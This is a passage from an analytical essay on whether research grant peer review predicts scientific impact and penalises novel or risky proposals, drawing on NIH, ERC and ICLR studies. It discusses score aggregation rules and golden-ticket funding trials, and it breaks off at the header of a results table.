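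The same calculation run backward would turn Fang's correlation of 0.09 within the top fifth into about 0.19 among all applicants. This is only a rough estimate, because citation counts are far from normally distributed. Even so, it suggests that range restriction explains part of the poor result and that the scores would be only modest predictors over the full range.

Lindner and Nakamura also objected that about 15% of the awards went to applications that would have lost if NIH had followed the scores strictly. Program staff had picked these applications because they seemed promising, so they weren't typical of poorly scored work. Among the roughly 1% of grants in Li and Agha's data with scores worse than 50, worse scores went with more citations, probably because an application needed an unusual strength to get funded despite such a score.

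Second, reviewers score the application, and the funded project may differ from it. NIH staff negotiate with applicants after the review and may have a weak experiment corrected or dropped. In the 2007–2008 data, NIH cut budgets and durations more, and took longer to make the award, when the score was worse. If reviewers identify a flaw and the applicant then fixes it, a good result makes the poor score look like a forecasting error, even though the review may have helped produce that result.

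They thought a proper test would fund applications at random across the entire range of scores and leave the plans unchanged. As of 2015, they wrote, nobody had run such a test. Both authors worked at the NIH center that organizes most of the agency's peer review, so they had a stake in defending it, but their statistical point is sound.

The low correlation fairly describes how much the scores help NIH choose among strong applications, which is the choice it mostly has to make. Because of range restriction, the correlation understates how well the scores sort all applications.

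### Projects below the payline

The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, a US economic stimulus law passed in February 2009, gave NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years. NIH spent some of it on applications that reviewers had judged worthwhile but whose scores had missed the payline. This let researchers see what such projects produced.

Danthi and colleagues (2015) compared 165 NHLBI R01 grants that the payline would have excluded with 458 that had met it. According to Wang, the first group's grants were shorter and smaller, but the two groups' citation impact per million dollars did not differ significantly.

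With groups of this size, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference. If results varied as much as the citations in Li and Agha's sample, the standard error of the difference would be about 18% of the average. Danthi and colleagues used a measure that adjusts for field and probably varies less, but they could still have missed a shortfall of 10 or 15%.

*Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) used more data, from grants across all of NIH. In 2009 alone, the agency used stimulus money to fund 3,869 applications that it had already reviewed but could not otherwise afford. Per dollar, these projects had 13.8% less citation impact than regular ones. They were also 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce an article in the top 5% by citations, but no more likely to end without a publication.

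The projects that reviewers and staff had placed above the line did somewhat better than those below it, mostly because they had more big successes. Park and colleagues could explain nearly all of the difference with facts available at the time, such as the team's size, its recent grant money and its institution's history of awards. This fits less well with Li and Agha's finding that scores kept most of their predictive value after similar controls. Reviewers may add less information beyond such facts when they are choosing between projects just above and just below the line.

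In a smaller comparison of NIH grants to small businesses, Gowder reports that 479 regular awards did about as well as, or only slightly better than, 19 stimulus awards from the same competitions, but 19 awards are too few to show much.

NIH chose the stimulus projects from rejected applications with good scores, not at random from all rejected applications. The projects are therefore evidence about proposals near the funding cutoff, but they provide little evidence about the large number of proposals with much worse scores.

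### What rejected applicants did next

Another approach is to follow the people. Scientists who lose a competition go on working, and their later papers are public.

Bornmann, Wallon and Ledin (2008), in *Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?*, traced applicants to two programs of the European Molecular Biology Organization. The organization accepted 130 of 668 applicants for postdoctoral fellowships and 39 of 297 applicants to its program for young group leaders. On average, the accepted applicants later had better publication and citation records than the rejected ones.

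That could show foresight, but there are two simpler explanations. The winners may already have been ahead, and the money may have helped them.

*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* illustrates the first effect. It pooled six studies of medical research competitions, each of which counted applicants' articles over similar periods before and after the funding decision. The winners' average rose from 15.0 to 17.6, and the losers' from 11.3 to 12.9. The winners finished 4.7 articles ahead, but they had started 3.7 ahead, so counting applicants' earlier articles would have been enough to predict most of the final gap.

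Jacob and Lefgren (2007) examined the second effect in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, which studied successful and unsuccessful NIH applicants from 1980 to 2000. In one analysis, they compared applicants just on either side of the funding line, who should otherwise have been similar. Winning an R01 led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They suggest that the effect was small partly because unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere.

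In the six medical studies, the winners' lead also grew by about one publication. The populations differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it means those publication counts can mostly be explained without assuming that the panels foresaw anything beyond the applicants' past records. Counting papers may be too crude to detect such foresight.

Li and Agha looked only at funded grants because of the same problem. If they had included rejected applications, they could not have separated the reviewers' judgment from the effect of the money. Studying only funded grants avoids this problem but restricts the range of scores that can be tested.

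### Citations as a yardstick

All these correlations use citations to measure the value of research. Lindner and Nakamura argue that citations are a poor measure of it. Scientists often cite a paper because it supports their argument, and they cite striking, statistically significant findings more than equally relevant findings of little or no effect. A careful experiment showing that a popular treatment does nothing may save money and lives but attract few citations. Some papers with more than a thousand citations have reported results that later proved invalid.

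Errors in measuring results can bias a study in either direction. If citations are partly random, reviewers will seem less skilled than they are. But the scientists who review proposals in a field also write the papers that cite the finished work. If they all undervalue the same idea, it will get bad scores and few citations, and the low citations will seem to confirm the scores. An unfashionable project that proves important 30 years later would count against the reviewers only if the study tracked results for that long.

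Citation and patent counts can miss results that take years to appear. Li and Agha stopped counting citations in 2013, so work from the latest grants they studied had only a few years to be cited. Commercial use can take even longer, and they thought their estimates of commercial value were too low because later patents were missing. An early citation count would also have missed much of the value of Capecchi's gene targeting, which came with later work in mice.

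It is also hard to tell which grant produced a paper. A scientist with three grants may acknowledge all of them in one paper, which then counts three times. Li and Agha therefore also counted everything an investigator published in the five years after approval. By that count, a one-point difference in percentile score went with a 1.0% difference in citations, compared with 1.6% when they counted only papers that acknowledged the grant. They had expected a drop because many of the added papers were unrelated to the proposal.

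Researchers have improved the measures somewhat. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants* uses a citation ratio that adjusts for a paper's field and age, and an estimate of its potential to lead to clinical use. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2015), in *Testing for the fairness and predictive validity of research funding decisions*, compared reviews of Austrian proposals with peer evaluations of the finished projects, and statistically estimated missing results. Experts evaluating a finished project can recognize a useful negative result, but they may still hold a mistaken belief they shared when the project was proposed.

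A minority of projects produce most of the results. In the program that Gallo and colleagues studied, 30% of the grants accounted for 89% of the citation impact. Half of the grants that Li and Agha studied had 116 citations or fewer, but the mean was 291 because a minority had many more.

This makes the output of a typical grant a poor guide to how well a funder has chosen. Suppose one program has ten projects worth 10 each, while another has nine projects worth 1 each and one worth 191. The second program is worth twice as much, even though nine of its ten projects did worse than every project in the first. An AUC based on above-median citations would not capture this difference, because it counts a grant just above the median the same as the most important discovery in the sample.

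The average reflects a rare big success only if the sample includes it. If one grant in a hundred leads to a breakthrough, a set of 100 such grants has a 37% chance of containing none. Two funders with equally good judgment could therefore report very different averages. A single grant can also distort a trend, so Gallo and colleagues removed one well-scored grant with exceptionally high citations. This is sensible when fitting a line, but a funder might care about that grant more than any other.

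Li and Agha's figures for the most-cited papers are the best evidence in the scores' favor. Their study covered enough grants to examine rare successes, and the scores predicted those better than they predicted ordinary output. The finding applies only to projects that NIH funded, so it can't show whether the agency rejected others with greater potential.

### Sorting the weak from the strong

Guthrie and colleagues (2018) reviewed 105 studies of grant peer review. According to Wang, they concluded that peer review predicts later performance only weakly, if at all. The effect with the best evidence was a penalty on innovative proposals, which is discussed in the next section.

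The scores are probably most useful for telling weak proposals from strong ones. Even Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can distinguish sound applications from seriously flawed ones, and reviewers agree much more when they assess the full range of proposals. But this ability has been tested directly less often than its wide acceptance suggests, because funders rarely pay for the proposals that reviewers rate worst. Rejected conference papers offer some support. Many later appear elsewhere, and those with better average scores earned more citations.

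Among funded grants, Li and Agha found no sign that good scores helped to avoid poorly cited papers. Grants with better scores produced slightly more papers in the bottom half by citations, probably because they produced more papers overall. The scores did help reviewers find more of the big successes.

Review scores do poorly at ranking strong proposals, which is where a payline relies on them most. When NIAID's payline was at the 12th percentile, an application at the 10th percentile was funded and one at the 14th usually was not. Based on Fang's figures, the expected difference between two such projects is about 38 citations, while individual grants vary by roughly 600. If citations followed a bell curve, the project with the better score would be cited more about 52% of the time.

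## Whether reviewers penalise novel and risky proposals

Guthrie and colleagues thought a penalty on innovative proposals was the best-documented effect of grant review. Many scientists believe that panels also penalise risk, but Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) note in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* that there was surprisingly little evidence for this before their study. They found that NIH renewed risky grants less often than safe ones. Both penalties are hard to detect because novel or risky proposals may also cover different topics, come from different people or be worse, so a low score doesn't show that the reviewer disliked the novelty or the risk.

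### An experiment at a medical school

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real competition at a US medical school. The school asked individual authors for short proposals with new ideas about an endocrine disease. It offered $2,500 to each of the top 12, with $1 million in seed grants to follow in a second round, and received 150 proposals averaging about six pages.

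The team recruited 142 reviewers from the school's most-published faculty. Roughly a third had published on the disease, another third had only worked with someone who had, and the rest had no connection to it. Each reviewer scored the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals on a scale of 1 to 10. The reviewers worked alone and did not know who had written the proposals. This produced 2,130 reviews, about 14 per proposal.

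To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian describe every proposal with keywords from the standard list that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index papers. They then calculated the share of each proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, which then held some 21 million biomedical articles. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if 13 were new, the share would be about 20%. The team ranked the proposals by this share, from the 1st percentile to the 100th. The method detects unusual combinations of topics, so a radical hypothesis about two things that scientists often study together would count as ordinary.

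Highly novel proposals got lower scores. Moving from the least to the most novel percentile was associated with a drop of 2.67 points on the ten-point scale (standard error 0.64). But scores followed an inverted U. They rose with novelty at the low end, and most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals.

The 2.67-point drop depends heavily on statistical controls. Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for topic, the author's publications and citations, the length of the text, the numbers of references and figures, and whether there was an introduction. They had all this information only for some authors from the school, which left 689 of the 2,130 pairs. Without controls, the drop was 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20, so the true drop could easily be zero. In the actual competition, novel proposals did about as well as the rest. The experiment suggests that they would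 have done better if reviewers had ignored their novelty.

The controls could have missed a hidden flaw in the novel proposals. Boudreau and colleagues argue that there was little room for one, because the controls explained nearly as much of the variation in scores as separate adjustments for every proposal would have. But novelty varies only from one proposal to another, and the school's own researchers had submitted just 72. With so few proposals and a separate control for each keyword, the controls could explain most of the differences in scores even if they left out something important.

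The team's earlier working paper, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), found a smaller penalty. It used all 2,130 pairs and fewer controls. Scores fell almost in a straight line as novelty increased, with no rise at low levels of novelty. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's score by 0.24 points, enough to drop it about seven places in a ranking of 150. The two versions measure novelty on different scales, but the published estimate comes to about 0.77 points per standard deviation, three times as much. Both versions find a penalty for the most novel proposals, but they differ on its size and on whether a little novelty helps.

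Random assignment gives firmer evidence that specialists are harsher. Reviewers who had never published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points higher on average than those who had. Boudreau and colleagues also compared the keywords of each reviewer's own papers with those of the proposal. Scores rose by about one point from the closest match to the most distant. Because reviewers were assigned at random, the difference can't be due to specialists receiving worse proposals. Specialists probably give lower scores because they notice more flaws. A funder that sends some proposals to close specialists and others to generalists could therefore disadvantage the first group.

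Danielle Li had found something like the opposite at NIH, where proposals that cited panel members were more likely to win. Boudreau and colleagues point out that NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss the proposals together.

### Why novel proposals lost points

Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that the penalty for novel proposals varied with the reviewer's distance from the topic. This is evidence against the idea that reviewers mark down novel work to protect their own research from competition, because the penalty should then be largest in the reviewer's own area.

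Uncertainty about unfamiliar ideas doesn't seem to explain the lower scores either. Uncertainty alone should make reviewers' scores vary more without lowering the average, but scores varied no more for novel proposals than for others. Reviewers furthest from the topic gave the highest scores, so reviewers didn't simply take off points whenever they knew less about a subject.

A third possibility is that reviewers expected novel projects to be harder to carry out. The 2012 version tested this using the separate feasibility ratings reviewers had given each proposal. These ratings accounted for only 23% of the novelty penalty.

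Boudreau and colleagues conclude that reviewers misjudge very novel ideas because they apply rules of thumb learned from familiar ones. They inferred this explanation because it best fit the pattern of scores after they had rejected the others, but they did not observe it directly.

They also accept that highly novel proposals might be worse on average. They doubt it because novel work has more varied outcomes, so accurate scores should vary more too. This argument is weak because if nobody can tell in advance which novel projects will succeed, even perfect forecasts of each project's expected value would be close together. The experiment did not compare scores with later results, so the reviewers who took off points for novelty may have been right.

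### Renewals at NIH

Azoulay and Greenblatt studied decisions with far more at stake and measured risk separately from novelty. Their data cover 103,164 grant cycles (funded periods of an R01 or similar grant) from 1980 to 2015. NIH renewed 45% of them. They could not see the applications, so they inferred each grant's risk from the papers it had produced, then tested whether NIH renewed riskier grants less often.

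They used four measures of risk. The table shows, in percentage points, how far the renewal rate of the riskiest tenth fell below that of the safest tenth.

| Measure | A grant counts as risky if | Gap in renewal rate | Gap among grants with similar output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | its papers range from hardly cited to very highly cited | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| Disruption | later papers cite its work but ignore the sources it built on | 11.1 | 4.6 |
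| Pivoting | its topics are new to the investigator | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Standing out | its topics are absent from other grants in the same field | 4.0 | 3.0 |

(For disruption, the tenths are those of all papers in PubMed, and each grant is placed by its most disruptive paper.)

The gaps in the third column are 9.5% to 24.4% of the average renewal rate, after adjusting for the investigator's age, citations and past funding, the institution, the study section and the year. The penalty appeared across NIH's institutes and changed little over the 35 years.

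Azoulay and Greenblatt hesitated to control for the number and quality of a grant's papers. A risky project that goes badly produces fewer papers, which may be why the scientist loses the renewal. If so, controlling for output would hide part of the penalty. But panels have good reason to care about output, so the last column includes this control. Three of the four gaps shrink. For disruption, the riskiest grants were renewed slightly more often than those in the middle, and the remaining gap comes from the high renewal rate of the least disruptive grants.

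All of these measures have problems. A wide range of citations may mean that the investigator tried something bold, or that one of the papers was poor. An investigator who has moved to a new topic may apply for a new grant instead of a renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt think that most grant holders do apply for renewal, because the success rate of renewal applications in 2015 (34.5%) was close to the share of all grants in their sample that NIH renewed that year (35.9%). They also found a similar penalty for pivoting whether or not the original proposal had announced the new direction, so investigators could be penalised at renewal for a change of topic that a panel had approved.

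They do not claim that risk caused the lower renewal rates. But they expect their figures to understate the penalty, because the sample leaves out proposals that NIH never funded and grants that led to no papers.

NIH was more likely to renew grants whose papers were more novel, and this advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty as the share of a grant's keyword pairs that had first appeared in the literature within the previous three years. Controlling for novelty hardly changed the risk penalty. Novelty had a correlation of 0.32 with pivoting but −0.07 with extreme outcomes, so a study that uses novelty as a stand-in for risk could easily get the wrong answer.

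Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that even a cautious agency will like novel proposals that seem safe, because it has a mandate to support new ideas. In 1984, for example, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. This contradicted decades of medical opinion but was fairly simple to test. Marshall swallowed the bacteria himself to show that they inflamed the stomach.

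NIH's reward for novelty may be consistent with the medical school's penalty. The medical school's reviewers saw only a plan, while NIH's renewal panels could also look at what the earlier grant had produced. Every grant in the NIH sample had produced at least one paper, so even novel ideas already had some results. Reviewers may accept novelty once it comes with results, but the two studies differ in so many other ways that this is only a plausible guess.

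Reviewers judge renewals partly on completed work, and a scientist whose risky project failed has less to show. Some of the penalty for risk may therefore reflect disappointing results rather than a dislike of risky plans.

### How a stated weakness changes a score

Gallo and Schmaling, in *Peer review* (2022), tested more directly how reviewers respond to risk. They asked 605 experienced reviewers to score imaginary proposals from two short summaries, like the summaries a panel member hears from a colleague who has read the application. One described a proposal with no weaknesses. The other described equally important and original research, but with a weakness in the approach, the investigator's experience or both.

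The second proposal got a worse overall score from 65% of reviewers when the investigator was inexperienced, 79% when the approach was uncertain and 88% when the summary mentioned both problems. Once a proposal had a weakness, reviewers' ratings of its importance and originality had less influence on the overall score, while their ratings of the approach remained influential. A weakness on one criterion also worsened ratings on others. For example, when only the approach was weaker, reviewers gave the investigator worse marks, although the summary praised the investigator as before.

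Gallo and Schmaling conclude that risks affect scores more than strengths do. Their design can't fully establish this, because they varied the risks but not the strengths, so we don't know how much scores would have improved if the research had been more important. They also wrote the risky summaries as weaker proposals, meant to earn a "good" score of 3 to 5 while the others were meant to earn a 1 or 2, so reviewers were partly right to score them worse. Only 4.5% of the people invited from one mailing list and 7.7% from the other completed the survey.

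The summaries described a "high potential for translational impact" without specifying the impact, but they gave a specific risk, which was that the later stages could not go ahead if the treatment proved toxic in the first. Gallo and Schmaling suggest that reviewers gave more weight to the risk partly because they had more information about it. Real proposals often have the same imbalance. A specialist can point to the exact experiment that might fail, but no one can describe an undiscovered result in that much detail, so the case against an ambitious plan may be clearer than the case for it.

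Reviewers disagreed more about the riskier summaries than about the flawless one, perhaps partly because scores for an excellent proposal cluster at the top of the scale. A reviewer's own taste for risk made no difference to the overall score, but the questionnaire measured openness to new experience in general, which may have little to do with judging research.

### Journals and other funders

Journal reviewers also judge novel work, but only after the research is finished. Teplitskiy and colleagues studied reviews at 49 journals for *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022). According to the University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don’t show bias against novelty* (2022), the main finding was that peer review favored novel work as long as it was well connected to the existing literature. Reviewers also disagreed no more about novel manuscripts than about others. If they had disagreed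 more, a journal that insisted on consensus could have rejected novel work even if no individual reviewer disliked it.

*Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, examines reviewers and editors separately. At the top journal, reviewers neither favored nor opposed novelty, but editors chose more of the novel manuscripts, even among those of similar quality. Novelty also had little connection with a submission's risk or success, as measured by citations.

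Novel papers may still take longer to get published. Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) describes a study of 700,000 publications in which journals took longer to handle the more novel ones.

Journal review is only partly comparable to grant review, because a grant panel has to judge whether a project will produce a result at all, while an editor already has a result and can ask whether it holds up. If reviewers object mainly to unproven novelty, they should tolerate novelty more in a finished paper than in a proposal, and these studies found roughly that.

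Evidence from the European Research Council (ERC) points toward a penalty for risk. The European Commission created the ERC in 2007 to support "high-risk/high-gain" research. *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) used data supplied by the ERC and found that applicants with a history of risky research were less likely to win grants. The disadvantage was especially large for early-career applicants, and it held even for applicants whose earlier work included major successes, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new study of the European Research Council* (2022).

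Veugelers and colleagues used the novelty of applicants' past papers as a proxy for risk. They dropped the word "risky" from the title when the study appeared in a journal as *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025). The change matters because novelty and risk behaved differently at NIH. Their data also cover the applicant's earlier papers, not the proposal, and a scientist known for unusual work may send the ERC an ordinary project, or the reverse.

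The journal version also reports that winning a grant led early-career scientists to do more highly novel research than unsuccessful applicants, partly because the latter cut back on it. Science|Business' *Funder has not lived up to its aim to back “high risk” proposals* adds that, according to the study, the ERC's panels take shortcuts because they have so many proposals to read.

A policy brief from the Research Council of Norway cites four studies that found a similar penalty on novelty, including one study of the Council's own grant reviews. A broader review by Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers also concludes that the evidence suggests a bias against risky research. But Veugelers led one of the four studies and coauthored the broader review, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the sources were independent.

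### Whether the penalty is a mistake

An agency that funds thousands of projects has little reason to avoid risk for its own sake, because a few large successes can make up for many failures. Penalising risky proposals makes sense if they are worth less, on average, than they seem.

Overconfidence could have this effect, and it would distort long shots the most. An applicant who claims a 90% chance of success may really have 80%, which is a slight exaggeration, while one who claims 10% may really have 3%. If the safe project is worth 10 when it succeeds and the long shot 200, as in the earlier example, the applicants' figures give expected values of 9 and 20. The true figures give 8 and 6, so the safe project is the better choice. A reviewer who can't check either claim has good reason to be more suspicious of the long shot.

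Azoulay and Greenblatt add that a failed bold project can look the same afterward as a bad idea, since neither leads to a paper or a patent. If panels were lenient toward anything risky, applicants could excuse weak proposals by calling them bold. Public agencies also have to show politicians a steady record of success. This helps explain why an agency might be cautious, but it does not make caution better for science.

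However, failed experiments can teach other scientists what to avoid, and the person who ran them gets little credit for it. A funder should therefore value a risky project more than the applicant's own prospects would suggest.

Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that society may benefit from a higher bar for risky work, but they offer two reasons to think NIH sets it too high.

They argue that a funder should tolerate the most risk when it knows least about what a line of research might be worth, because trying it can teach the most then. At NIH, the penalty was generally larger for new investigators and in more novel areas, where reviewers had the least information. Among the most novel grants, however, the penalty was clearly larger for pivoting and standing out, but not for extreme outcomes or disruption.

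A panel that weighs the evidence carefully might also penalise newcomers more for disappointing results. When reviewers know little about an investigator, they learn a lot from the results of her first grant, so they should react more strongly if those results are poor. One poor grant should change their opinion of a famous scientist much less.

Azoulay and Greenblatt also use patents to argue that NIH demands more from risky grants than from safe ones. If it does, the risky grants that win renewal should turn out better. Among renewed grants, they counted how often patents cited each grant's papers. The riskiest tenth received about 46% more patent citations than grants in the middle of the range when risk was measured by extreme outcomes, 115% more when measured by disruption and 36% more when measured by pivoting. The 16% difference for standing out could be due to chance.

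These differences held up fairly well among grants with similar output, except for extreme outcomes, where the riskiest grants lost their advantage and the safest tenth had about 64% more patent citations than the middle. The counts also cover papers from the period in which the researchers measured risk, so they mostly describe work NIH had already paid for. Azoulay and Greenblatt also looked at the next funding period and again found better results for risky grants, although investigators who had pivoted published fewer papers.

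The patent figures make it hard to argue that the riskier grants NIH renewed were poor investments. They are weaker evidence that NIH held those grants to a higher standard, because funded risky projects can be worth more on average even when the standard is the same. Suppose a panel funds every project worth at least 5, and it sees three safe projects worth 4, 6 and 8 and three risky ones worth 4, 6 and 20. The funded risky projects are worth 13 on average and the funded safe ones 7. A fair test would compare risky and safe grants that barely won renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt could not identify those grants because NIH does not normally give outside researchers the review scores.

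## How scores become funding decisions

A funder can turn down bold work even if none of its reviewers dislikes novelty or risk, because it has to combine several opinions into one decision. Suppose three reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 9, where 9 is best. Proposal A gets 7, 7 and 7, and proposal B gets 9, 9 and 2. If the funder can afford only one, its choice depends on how it combines the scores.

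| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 7 | 6.7 | A |
| Lowest score | 7 | 2 | A |
| Middle score (median) | 7 | 9 | B |
| Highest score | 7 | 9 | B |

Two of the three reviewers prefer B, yet a funder that averages the scores picks A.

Whether that is a mistake depends on how much value each score represents. Suppose work scored 9 is worth 100, work scored 7 is worth 20 and work scored 2 is worth nothing. If the funder averaged those values instead of the scores, A would get 20 and B about 67. But if a 9 is worth only slightly more than a 7, A is the better choice. Because a few projects account for most of the results, the difference in value between a 7 and a 9 may often be large, but reviewers can't use a nine-point scale to show that one project could be worth ten times another.

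### How one reviewer can sink a proposal

Averaging also gives critics more power than supporters when money is short. Suppose a funder supports proposals that average at least 7.5. If two reviewers give a proposal 9 and the third gives it 4, the average is 7.3 and the proposal fails. But if two reviewers give it 6, even a 9 from the third raises the average only to 7, which is still too low. The funding line is near the top of the scale, so a reviewer can lower the average much more than raise it. A smaller budget raises the line and makes the imbalance worse.

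In a study of UK social science proposals, Jerrim and de Vries found that a single negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from around 55% to around 25%, even when the other reviews were good. Averaging the scores could produce much of that drop without anyone giving the negative review special weight.

Funding boards that make their own decisions also tend to follow reviewers' average score. Wang cites a study by Sorrell and colleagues (2018) of 1,561 reviews of 280 applications. The average score predicted the board's decision with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for a single reviewer's score.

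### What scientists would do with the same scores

NIH traditionally ranked applications by their average score, so two applications with the same average ranked equally even if reviewers agreed about one and disagreed about the other. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) tested whether scientists would also rank projects by average score. In their main experiment, 313 biomedical researchers who had held NIH grants ranked four projects in each of four rounds. The titles and abstracts came from real grants, but Carson and colleagues invented 30 reviewer scores for each project and showed them with their average and spread.

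The scientists cared most about the average score, but they also tended to prefer projects on which reviewers disagreed. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower for each additional unit of variance. Proposal B's variance is 10.9 and A's is zero, so at that rate B's variance would offset a difference of about 1.1 points, which is more than the gap between their averages. The result fits this case somewhat loosely, because the scientists also liked high outliers, and B's outlier is low.

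In the experiment, the preference for projects with more varied scores was modest. Raising a project's average score by one standard deviation increased its chance of selection by 18 percentage points, while raising the variance of its scores by one standard deviation increased it by 1.8 points. Carson and colleagues applied these preferences to four sets of scores, two of them from real competitions, and found that about 4–6% of the funded projects would have changed. When they used the preferences of scientists whose own work was closest to the projects, about 10% would have changed.

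Those relative insiders favored projects that reviewers disagreed about, while scientists whose research was far from a project's topic gave almost no weight to disagreement. The difference was larger among scientists who said they always opened the abstracts, which suggests that it came from understanding the projects. Specialists give harsher scores in their own area, as Boudreau and colleagues found, but they may still be more willing than outsiders to fund a project that divides their colleagues.

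A separate experiment tested the effect of money. Another 250 scientists each chose four projects out of ten and then had to drop one. Reviewers tended to disagree more about the dropped project than about the three that were kept. But when the scientists could add a fifth project instead, they did not favor disputed ones. These choices partly support the claim by Francis Collins, a former NIH director, that tight budgets make review more conservative.

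The study shows that experienced grant winners would fund somewhat more disputed projects than an averaging rule does. Its main limitation is that the projects had no outcomes, so it can't show that disputed projects turn out better. It also compares scientists' choices with NIH's formula, not with the choices of agency staff, and only about 9% of the scientists contacted completed the experiments.

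### What happens when reviewers see one another's scores

The scientists in Carson's experiment did not give negative scores extra weight. Replacing a 5 with a 1 hurt a project about as much as replacing a 5 with a 9 helped it. But they were judging other people's scores, and reviewers may react differently when a colleague disagrees with their own score.

*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) studied this in two real competitions at a US medical school, with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. Each reviewer scored a proposal alone, then saw a range of scores presented as other reviewers' and could revise the original score. The researchers had made up the range and varied it at random. Reviewers did not know who the others were, so rank and reputation could not influence the result.

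Compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points on average, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. If one reviewer gives a proposal an 8 and another gives it a 4, and each reacts to the other's score by the average amount, the scores become 7.24 and 4.45. Their mean falls from 6 to about 5.85, whereas a proposal that both reviewers had scored 6 would stay at 6.

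The imbalance is less certain than it looks from those two averages. Reviewers who began with a very high score could not see a higher one, and those who began very low could not see a lower one. Reviewers who started in the middle could see either, and their scores moved 0.63 points down after they saw lower scores and 0.56 up after they saw higher ones. Adjusting for the exact starting score changed these figures to 0.66 and 0.50. Lower scores had the larger effect in all of these comparisons, but the difference may be quite small.

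The reviewers' written explanations suggest a possible cause. When reviewers had seen lower scores, 85% of their comments discussed the proposal's merits, and many described weaknesses they had missed or given too little weight. When they had seen higher scores, 74% of their comments discussed the merits, and more reviewers simply wrote that they were confident in their judgment. Reviewers are apparently more likely to look again for faults after seeing a colleague's low score than to look again for strengths after seeing a high one.

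Lane and colleagues also looked at 160 cases in which the invented scores happened to match what the other reviewers really thought. Reviewers lowered their scores in 25% of these cases and raised them in 9%. In a ranking based on these cases, the revisions would have replaced four of the ten winners in one competition and two of the five in the other. The scores also moved closer together, so a funder who looked only at the final scores would see less disagreement than the reviewers started with.

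Lane and colleagues infer that sharing scores favors conservative projects because it favors those with the fewest weaknesses. They did not measure how risky the projects were or track the projects' outcomes. The inference is plausible if bold proposals have more visible weaknesses, as Gallo and Schmaling's survey suggests. But some weaknesses that reviewers find on a second look are real, and in those cases the lower score is a better forecast.

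### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation, has used golden tickets since 2017 in its Villum Experiment program. According to Villum Fonden's *Villum Experiment selection process*, the program has 21 reviewers from outside Denmark's research institutions. Three reviewers rate each anonymous application, and the reviewers never meet. The foundation ranks the applications by these ratings, but each reviewer can also cast one "decisive vote".

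That vote does not quite guarantee funding. Villum Fonden "strives to grant" every application that receives one, but applicants must still pass a CV check. The foundation describes the vote as a flag that the board needs strong arguments to overrule.

A generous reviewer can give ten proposals a 9 but has only one ticket, so using it should show which proposal the reviewer believes in most. A reviewer could still use the ticket on a friend's proposal or a favorite theory, though hiding the applicants' names helps prevent favoritism toward friends.

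The US National Science Foundation (NSF) also wants to try golden tickets. Its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) proposes a Metascience Unit, which would study how to fund research and test the tickets as a way to "make bolder bets on novel ideas". In September 2026, NSF's acting director, Brian Stone, said in support of the trials in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* that tickets could rescue ideas too divisive for a committee, and that the chance to exercise independent judgment could attract better reviewers.

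The same budget request would cut NSF's funding by 54% and reduce the number of research grants from 5,800 in 2025 to 2,100, Zhang reports in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* (2026). If panels respond as the scientists in Carson's budget experiment did, cuts that large would remove disputed projects, and the tickets would restore a few. Some researchers also distrust the plan for the new office. In Zhang's *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan* (2026), Mary Feeney, a former NSF program director, argues that such an office must be independent and not serve a political agenda.

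Reviewers would have many proposals on which to use golden tickets. Wang examined votes on 239 proposals that the Swiss National Science Foundation had turned down, and for 53 of them (22%), at least one reviewer had voted above the funding line. But a ticket can't help a proposal that nobody on the panel likes, such as Capecchi's gene-targeting project, which his reviewers unanimously disliked in 1980.

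Little is known about whether tickets lead to better research. The published study of Villum's decisive votes used interviews and surveys to examine how grant holders saw risk. It did not compare the results of the chosen projects with those of projects another rule would have picked.

### A test on rejected conference papers

Wang tested the idea behind golden tickets using submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. ICLR publishes each reviewer's score even for papers it rejects, and many of those papers later appear elsewhere and are cited. Outside researchers can't get such scores from NIH or NSF.

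The study covers 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020. Wang asked what would have happened if the conference had used different rules to accept a few more of them. The main comparison added places equal to 10% of the papers accepted each year, or 686 in all. The outcome was a paper's citation percentile, which is its position among all that year's submissions by citations over about two years, so a higher percentile means more citations.

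To imitate a golden ticket, Wang looked for papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer. He measured this by the gap between the two highest scores, adjusted for the paper's average score and the number of reviewers. The table compares this rule and three others with a lottery among all rejected papers. The last column gives the 95% interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

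| Rule for the extra places | Gain over a lottery, in percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
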